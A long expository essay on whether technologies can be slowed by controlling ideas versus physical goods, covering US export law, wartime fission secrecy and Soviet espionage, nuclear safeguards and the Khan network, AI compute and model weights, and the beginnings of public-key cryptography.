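# Can a technology be slowed when its ideas spread worldwide? Controls on research and controls on physical products

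## Why an idea is harder to control than an object

Technology control is the effort by governments, and sometimes by scientists, to stop, slow or steer a technology. Its tools include research secrecy, export licences, funding limits, treaties and voluntary pauses in laboratory work. Governments tried to control nuclear physics around the Second World War, and later encryption, genetic engineering, influenza research and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm, so few people have wanted to ban it outright.

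Every attempt to slow a technology works against diffusion, the spread of knowledge or technology through publication, people, products, copying or theft. A technology spreads partly as objects, such as machines, materials and chips, and partly as ideas, which are much harder to control.

### A machine tool and the paper that describes it

A government might want to stop a rival's weapons factories from getting both a computer-controlled mill that cuts metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and a journal paper that explains how the mill corrects its errors.

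Only one factory can use a mill at a time, but a thousand can use the method in a paper at once. Economists call the method nonrival because one person's use leaves no less of it for others. They distinguish this from excludability, which is the ability to keep others from using a thing. A secret method is nonrival but still excludable as long as it stays secret, and publishing it ends that. So a government that wants to control an idea has to keep excluding people from it, because one person's use of the idea doesn't prevent another's.

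Ideas are also harder to control because they are easier to copy. A second mill costs nearly as much as the first in steel, bearings and skilled labour, and a rival who smuggles in three mills gets only those three. Copying the paper costs nothing, so a single leak can supply everybody.

The mill also weighs several tonnes. Exporting it requires a crate, a shipper and a customs form, and the buyer will later need spare parts. Someone can email the paper abroad, or an engineer who has read it can carry its ideas across the border from memory, without a customs officer seeing either.

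Then there is recall. A government can seldom fetch a mill back, but it can cut off the spare parts and wait for the machine to wear out. Nobody can make readers forget a paper. Control over an idea therefore has to come before release, and even then it often comes late. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) repeats an earlier panel's warning that by the time scientists submit a manuscript, much of its content may have spread through colleagues and conference talks. Early restraint does happen. In 2013, as the National Academies recount, Californian researchers found a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin and kept its genetic details to themselves, because they knew of no antidote. (Existing antitoxins later turned out to work.)

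An idea is also harder to control because a rival's engineers may work out a method without ever seeing the paper, whereas locking up a mill does not cause another one to appear elsewhere. The likelihood of such independent rediscovery depends on how good the rival is. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the result but not skilled enough to find it themselves. Secrecy delays these rivals, but it does little against a first-rate rival, who will find the method anyway, or an incompetent one, who could not have used the paper.

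Scientists often go further and argue that holding back is pointless because someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a guide to conduct. They argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation is self-fulfilling. Their argument has force among researchers who can coordinate, but much less against a foreign weapons programme, which would not join the agreement.

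### What holds ideas back

On this comparison ideas look close to uncontrollable. Yet most people who read the paper could not build the mill, for two reasons.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that a written account does not convey. A machinist, for example, can hear when a cut is going wrong, which no journal article will teach. Sociologists have made the same point about the design of nuclear weapons. Tacit knowledge spreads through hiring, training and years of working alongside other people, which is slower than email and easier to see.

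Using an idea also requires physical goods. The error-correcting method is useless without precision bearings, sensors and a controller, and perhaps only a handful of firms make them well enough. Such goods are a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers through which a government can monitor or restrict the whole technology. A government can therefore control an idea indirectly, by restricting what people need in order to use it.

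Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, apply both points to US export policy. They write that a country developing a technology on its own will take longer if facilities and expertise are hard to acquire, even if it has the materials. They expect efforts to deny access to fail when a technology is almost entirely software. Of the five technologies they examined, they judged computer vision impossible to control because it is largely intangible and already widespread. Quantum computing and quantum sensing seemed controllable for a limited time because the United States led, the field was young and key materials were hard to get. Gallagher and colleagues call these judgements of feasibility subjective, and they are not based on measured delays.

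AI depends on both objects and ideas. Compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems, comes from chips in buildings, so it behaves like the mill. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given AI capability, behaves like the paper. If a new method halves the compute that a task needs, a rival can do twice as much of that task with the chips it already has. This is one reason a limit on hardware can become less effective over time.

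Model weights fall between an idea and an object. They are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Making the file may take an enormous amount of compute, but copying it takes almost none. A developer can keep the file secret, but others can still make their own. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI publicly described its text generator GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, for fear that they would be used to mass-produce fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that holding back part of the work was futile. The students worked from the published description, so they replicated GPT-2 rather than rediscovering it independently. Their version still shows that keeping the file secret gives little protection when the method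 is public and the compute is affordable.

### Where US law draws the line

The United States has had to turn these differences into rules. As Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), the Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses arms, and the Commerce Department licenses commercial goods with possible military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security handles this licensing under the Export Administration Regulations.

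Shipping the mill abroad is an export, and the exporter may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) also covers transmission, so emailing the mill's confidential drawings to another country is an export too. Lawyers call this an intangible transfer. Under the same rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This provision covers source code, which a programmer can read and learn from, but not object code, which only a machine reads.

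The definition of a release is broad. According to Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021), a release can happen when a foreign national inspects plans, hears an explanation, or practises the technology under the guidance of someone who knows it. Tacit knowledge passes by the third route. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* gives a similar rationale, that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* notes in part, so the rule depends on immigration status and has little to do with a person's loyalties.

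The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from the regulations unclassified technology that anyone can obtain without restriction through a library, an open conference or a website. The government can therefore refuse a licence for the mill but has no say under these rules over a published article about it. The two exceptions are some encryption software and any computer file for making a firearm or its frame that someone has posted online in a form ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. People can use such a file without understanding the technology, and the law treats it much as it treats a product.

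US law also exempts much research before anyone has published it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets the conditions. The work must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A short delay in publication to protect a patent does not remove the exemption. Researchers lose it if they agree to let a sponsor suppress results, but they regain it once that restriction ends. The exemption covers only what comes out of the research. A university group may freely discuss its own measurements of the mill with a foreign student who helps to take them, but the maker's secret drawings remain controlled even in the same room.

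British practice is stricter on timing. *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), guidance from the Higher Education Export Control Association (HEECA), says that controlled data remains controlled until it is published, even if its holder intends to publish it. It adds that publication never removes controls on physical goods.

### The 1982 Corson report and the 1985 directive

The American exemption came out of a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, officials in Washington were alarmed at how much Soviet weaponry owed to American science, and they called for tighter controls that would cover journal articles and meetings between scientists. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. His panel concluded in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of US technology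 by many routes, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

The Reagan administration built on that finding in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where security requires control over federally funded research, agencies should use classification and decide on it before they award a grant. This gives researchers a clear choice between open and secret work, with no research that is unclassified but still restricted.

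However, the directive ends by allowing restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole.

The directive has still lasted. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) finds that its principles still largely govern federal policy. It also reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged those principles valid in 2024. JASON listed what had changed since 1985: commercial innovation matters more to military power, universities work closer to the market, and China competes with the United States in civilian technology in a way the Soviet Union never did.

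Washington has responded by restricting research partnerships but not the publication of results. According to the Association of American Universities, the defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon money from universities that conduct fundamental research with foreign institutions on an official list. In 2026 the Defense Department, by then renamed the Department of War, audited 30 universities and counted more than 80 terminations of relationships and related steps, according to *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, a release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The count does not show whether any foreign laboratory learned less as a result, and laboratories on the list can still read the open papers these universities publish.

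### Preventing, delaying and staying ahead

People who argue about technology controls often have different aims in mind. Some want to prevent a technology, so that nobody builds it. Some want to delay it, so that it arrives later for everyone. Others want to preserve or widen a lead over a rival, which the leader can do while still developing the technology as fast as it can.

Suppose a leading country would reach some capability in five years and its rival in eight, each relying on its own work.

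| Policy | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Prevention | Never | Never | None |
| Two-year delay for both | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 years |
| Two-year delay for the rival only | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Two-year pause by the leader only | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |

The fourth row shows the effect of an export control that works perfectly, which does not delay the date when the technology first exists. The last row shows a unilateral pause, in which one country or group halts or slows its work while others stay free to continue. This pause does delay the technology's first arrival, but the leader loses most of its lead. These figures change if the rival has been copying the leader, because a pause then leaves the rival with less to copy.

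Current US policy clearly aims to keep the country's technological lead. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) tells agencies to identify where the country should compete for advantage, where it should deny advantage to adversaries, and where mutual restraint would serve US interests. Its examples of restraint are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space. It adds that preparing for dangerous new technologies "cannot mean halting technological progress". Critics who fault chip export controls for failing to stop AI are therefore judging them by a goal the government never adopted.

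In their historical review, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denying dual-use technology to determined states slowed them but rarely stopped them, and that it spurred some to develop their own. Anyone who wanted to prevent the spread of the technology would call that a failure, but the delay might have been enough for someone who needed ten years to negotiate a treaty or build a defence.

To judge an attempt to slow a technology, we need to answer four questions. What did the controls cover: a result, a skill, a material or a machine? How did others get it, by leak, theft, purchase or independent rediscovery? How long was the delay, and for whom, since a control may hold back a small state for decades and a great power for months? And what harm did the controls do? The Congressional Research Service describes the harm that governments most easily overlook: restrictions meant to protect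 national security can slow the science on which that security depends. Foreign-born people make up more than a fifth of the American scientific and technical workforce, and rules about who may enter which laboratory affect them first.

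## Nuclear fission: secret physics and guarded material

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which could drive a power station or a bomb. A country that wants a bomb needs the knowledge to make one and fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1939 nobody had any fissile material to guard, so physicists made the first attempt at control by trying to keep their findings secret. Governments later guarded both the knowledge and the material, and were much more successful with the material.

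### Szilard's appeal to Joliot-Curie

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that the secrecy he proposed was alien to science.

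News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard tried again. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot-Curie that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to emit neutrons. The letter that Weart summarises was much vaguer. In it, Szilard raised the possibility of holding back papers and promised to cable if anyone in New York reached a decision. Weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Paris that he too was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does emit neutrons.

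Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing independently. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he went along with a majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to protect their claims to have been first. The journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along too.

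That left the French, who had several reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And they had read an American news release in which a Washington laboratory already seemed to be announcing neutrons from fission. Szilard replied that the Washington result concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, and that the laboratory had promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

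The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), blames a letter that an American sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Either way, the French saw what looked like a breach and had no way to check it.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission emits between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. One warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to the authorities in Berlin. Weart believes the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and that Szilard had very nearly succeeded. Success would probably have gained less than this suggests. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing such experiments, so their silence could have kept the number secret for some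 months. But the discovery of fission was already public, and Columbia had just shown how quickly a second good laboratory could take the next step on its own.

### Censorship by committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while their colleagues in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard pressed the small US government committee on uranium to act. He suggested paying young physicists who held back their work, since those without a reputation had the most to lose by not publishing. In April 1940 an admiral who sat in on the committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

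Szilard had already begun keeping research secret, one paper at a time. He withheld a long paper of his own on nuclear reactors and talked a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, into holding back his thesis. Anderson and Fermi then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group's work, eventually asked Fermi to comply. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissile element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

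Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had made element 93. Now called neptunium, it is the first step on the path to plutonium that Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission, so they were not defying anybody by publishing it. A voluntary system depends on authors to recognise which results are dangerous, and these two very able physicists had failed to do so.

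Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already setting up a censorship committee under the National Research Council. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and he circulated them to a few colleagues before telling the editors whether to print them. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary and says it was still nominally in effect in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists argued over when to release the secret research.

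The fall of France persuaded physicists to accept in 1940 what they had refused in 1939. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such plan. Breit's scheme was also easier to run because it needed the cooperation of American editors and authors, whereas Szilard's had needed the consent of a rival in Paris.

The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments later in 1940 that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project had other problems. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018),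 describes a divided community of scientists whose best-known member, Werner Heisenberg, asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum in 1942. A correct figure for carbon would have given Germany a cheaper route to a reactor, but Germany would still have lacked the will to pay for a bomb.

### What Moscow learned

Breit's committee did not foresee that censorship would help reveal the American project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb project, tells the story in The New York Review of Books (1995).

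Spies probably influenced Moscow more than Flerov did. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the drop in published fission papers confirmed Soviet physicists' fears and made them lobby Moscow harder. However, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. In October 1941 Moscow received from its spies a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at first, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. After further intelligence came in, Stalin ordered a modest research effort in September 1942.

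Soviet physicists could also work things out for themselves. After some hesitation, Peierls had published a paper on calculating how much material a bomb would need. He and Otto Frisch used it in the memorandum that launched the British project. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper for their own calculation before the German invasion interrupted them.

The most damaging leaks came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team there, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied at the laboratory, according to *Oscar Seborer*, and in 2019 historians identified Seborer himself as another spy there. Khariton later told Holloway that he and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, chose to copy the American design because they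 were under pressure to be quick. Khariton's team still had to check everything because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable.

The US government then published a good deal itself. Days after Hiroshima it released a report by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, partly to settle what people who had worked on the project could say in public. The report left out the details of weapon design but described the wartime programme and the main routes its scientists had followed. It even stated that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than expected, the finding Pegram had asked Fermi to hold back. Peierls writes that the report helped Soviet scientists choose among the possibilities. They had also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which secrecy could not have hidden. Two weeks after the attack, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet state's highest priority.

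The Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Physics Today (1996) reports that the Americans had set up a long-range detection system just in time, and that without it the test might have remained secret.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, shocked Washington by coming so early. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five years. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to overestimate more. Groves understood the industrial obstacles very well, and they did slow the Soviet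 project more than the physics did, but he did not foresee that Stalin would divert so much from the civilian economy to overcome them.

### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

Congress had by then written nuclear secrecy into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Such information was "born secret", meaning that it was secret without an official having to mark it so, and it stayed secret until the government chose to release it. The law made no exception for someone who had worked it out alone without seeing a classified paper. The Act also gave the government a monopoly on fissile material.

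Issues in Science and Technology describes several harms caused by this system. The law shut private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended it in 1954. It also damaged relations with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Officials who accused critics of disloyalty could withhold the relevant evidence from the critics' lawyers on security grounds. The magazine calls the system ineffective at halting proliferation. That is fair with regard to the Soviet Union, but we cannot infer from it what weaker states would have done with open access to American designs.

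The main court test of the doctrine came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had drawn on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that restricted data remained restricted no matter who had worked it out. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, granted an injunction. American courts very rarely forbid a publication in advance, but Warren feared that wrongly allowing this one could contribute to nuclear war.

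While the magazine appealed, a researcher found reports containing related classified information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed them by mistake. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. By suing, officials had also confirmed to foreign weapons programmes that Morland was broadly right.

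No higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is compatible with freedom of speech, and the doctrine remains law. Judges later faced the question in a different form when they had to rule on computer code.

### Three physicists and a library

The Livermore laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, had already tested how much protection secrecy gave. Its Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, tested whether a few competent outsiders could design a nuclear weapon. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience took part, though no more than two at a time. The laboratory gave them the open literature but no classified information. When they described an experiment they wanted done, the staff told them what result they would have got. By 1967 they had produced a design on paper, which the laboratory's specialists judged credible.

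The experiment showed that secrecy about basic principles no longer protected much by the mid-1960s, but it did not show that three graduates could make a bomb. The physicists never had to build anything, and their imaginary country already had fissile material. They were also very well trained, and a major laboratory helped whenever they needed a measurement.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued the other side in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American weapons designers told them that calculation was not enough, and that they also relied on judgement learned over years of working with older designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that as the bomb spread, countries that had another country's plans still had to solve many problems afresh, as Khariton's team did. They concluded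 that if all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent them, not simply copy them. Even a ban on testing might cause some of the knowledge to disappear.

American experience gives them some support. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government had lost the ability to make a classified material used in one of its warheads. Few records of the process had survived, most of the people who knew it had retired or left, and recovering the ability took years.

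That example also shows the argument's limits, because the government did recover the process, and a modern warhead built to exacting standards requires far more craft than a crude bomb. Most countries' first nuclear tests have succeeded, although few of their designers had ever worked with anyone who had built a weapon. The Nth Country team had no such contact either. A state rebuilding its programme would also know from the start that a bomb is possible, which the Manhattan Project did not. Gordin notes that no country has yet built a bomb faster than the Americans, who took three and a half years. MacKenzie and Spinardi could cite that as evidence for tacit knowledge, but the need to produce fissile material would explain it equally well.

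### Why inspectors can count material

Fissile material does not occur in nature in a form that will explode. A state has to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of one rare form, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Both routes need specialised plants, and relatively few manufacturers make the equipment for them. Inspectors can weigh the product, and laboratories can detect traces that the plants leave on surfaces and in their surroundings. Inspectors can therefore check how much plutonium a state says it owns, though not what it says its physicists know.

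In a crude first attempt to monopolize the material, Groves's agents bought 97 per cent of the world's known uranium during and after the war, mostly from the Belgian Congo, as Gordin recounts. But few people had looked for uranium, because it had hardly any uses. Once governments wanted it, prospectors found plenty, and the monopoly ended.

A lasting system of controls needed the consent of states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began signing in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, which became the agency's main task. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate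 towards disarmament.

The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and return to check whether anything has moved. If a government takes material for a bomb, their job is to discover it early enough for other governments to respond, but they have no power to stop it themselves.

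The system has had serious gaps. For two decades inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large enrichment programme elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a further, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information. Members can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

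Promoting peaceful nuclear power also spread some of the means to make weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began sharing civilian technology in 1953, probably sped up proliferation, though it also led to many of today's controls. Vermeer finds that effective governance of several technologies has tended to focus on physical things, and that controls on information are often necessary but not enough. Some writers on AI treaties have taken nuclear inspection as a model because it, too, focuses on physical things.

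### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round both kinds of control. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. He took home centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on both.

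From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold designs, components and whole machines to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and offered technical help. Businessmen and engineers in Europe, Turkey, South Africa and Dubai took part, and a factory in Malaysia made components. Many items looked like ordinary industrial goods, so an export official who saw one shipment had little reason to suspect a nuclear programme.

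American and allied authorities exposed the network in October 2003, when they diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December and handed over its equipment and documents on weapon design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

The authorities could remove the machines from Libya, but the designs were harder to contain. Investigators later found that members of the network had stored sensitive drawings as computer files, and nobody could establish how many copies existed. Yet after years of buying, Libya had not enriched any uranium. It had the plans and many of the parts, but too few people who could assemble a working plant. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although it concerns making material more than designing weapons. Iran and North Korea, which had stronger engineering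 of their own, got much further with what they bought. Even the network's successes came slowly enough for intelligence services to have time to notice them.

### Nine nuclear states

In the early 1960s, four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them. In 2024, Vermeer counted only ten states that had ever built or acquired them. One of those, South Africa, had dismantled its arsenal, leaving nine nuclear-armed states.

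Kennedy was arguing for arms control when he gave those numbers, so they are a poor baseline. In the 1940s, American officials had made the opposite mistake and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Still, many informed people shared Kennedy's fear, and nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than they expected.

Material controls cannot explain most of this. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could have built or obtained the bomb. Japan has its own enrichment and reprocessing plants and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, all of it under inspection, so a shortage of material does not explain why it has no bomb. It has relied on American protection instead, as West Germany did. Other countries did not want nuclear weapons enough to build or keep them. Sweden pursued a bomb in the 1950s and gave up in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rivalry,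 and South Africa disarmed once it felt less threatened.

For determined states with weaker industry, the material mattered more. Iraq spent the 1980s trying to produce enough material for a bomb and had not succeeded when war ended the effort in 1991. Libya's spending achieved even less.

South Korea and Taiwan show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Taiwan started secret weapons work in the late 1960s and South Korea in the early 1970s, and the United States made both stop. The alliance allowed it to threaten to withdraw military protection, but it could also threaten their supplies of nuclear fuel and equipment. It knew what to demand because a weapons programme needs particular plants. Inspections help even without threats, because a government finds it easier to go without nuclear weapons if it can see that its neighbours' plutonium is still in storage.

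On this evidence, alliances and lack of demand explain most of why there are only nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than forecast. Material controls explain why several governments that wanted the bomb failed to get it or needed decades, and they made it safer for other governments to go without it. Nobody can calculate each factor's share, because we cannot observe a world with the same alliances but no safeguards.

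### How much delay did secrecy gain?

The Soviet case offers the best evidence because historians can date its main steps. Fuchs's description of the bomb reached Moscow in June 1945, but the first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium did not start until June 1948. Soviet designers therefore had a detailed plan for three years without the plutonium to build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months after the reactor started.

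The Soviet project was short mainly of uranium and industry. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough ore. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on his first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it, judging by figures Holloway gave the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947 but missed that date by two years, even though he had the American design.

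American secrecy therefore delayed the Soviet Union very little, perhaps by the few months it took to check stolen information. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported that, by some estimates, the spies together saved Soviet scientists about two years, so without spies the Soviet test would have come in about 1951. That is close to the longest delay secrecy could have achieved, because Soviet physicists were good enough to work out the physics themselves and would have needed the same uranium, reactors and factories whatever they knew.

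British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and came home with extensive first-hand knowledge, although the 1946 Act then cut them off from American help. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. It took longer than the Soviet Union, despite having better knowledge, because it gave the project far fewer resources.

Withholding the carbon figure from Germany might have been worth more than all later secrecy, but no one can say how much, because the German programme never became large enough for its mistake about carbon to be the only obstacle. By 1967, secrecy about basic design had lost most of its value against small states. Published research still could not supply such a state with fissile material or with people who knew how to run the plants that make it.

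## Cryptography: export controls on mathematics and code

Cryptography, the study of methods for keeping messages secret, shows what happens when a government tries to control an idea and has no scarce material to guard. A state that can design a nuclear bomb still has to make the plutonium, but anyone who knows how a cipher works needs only a computer to run it. Until the 1970s the most advanced methods belonged to government agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

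### The same discovery, made twice

Older ciphers use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so the two parties have to share that key before they can communicate securely. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The recipient makes a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. This relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover sufficiently large primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

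James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, was the first to think of public-key encryption. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage huge numbers of secret keys, which everyone assumed were unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls finding a wartime Bell telephone company report on a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which an eavesdropper cannot do. Ellis saw that two people might not need a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption, and he worked out a proof in bed one night. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, showed that such a system could exist, using imaginary look-up tables far too big to build, but offered no practical method.

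In November 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, described a method of public-key encryption in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), which is little more than a page long. His method is essentially the one that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found in 1977, now called RSA.
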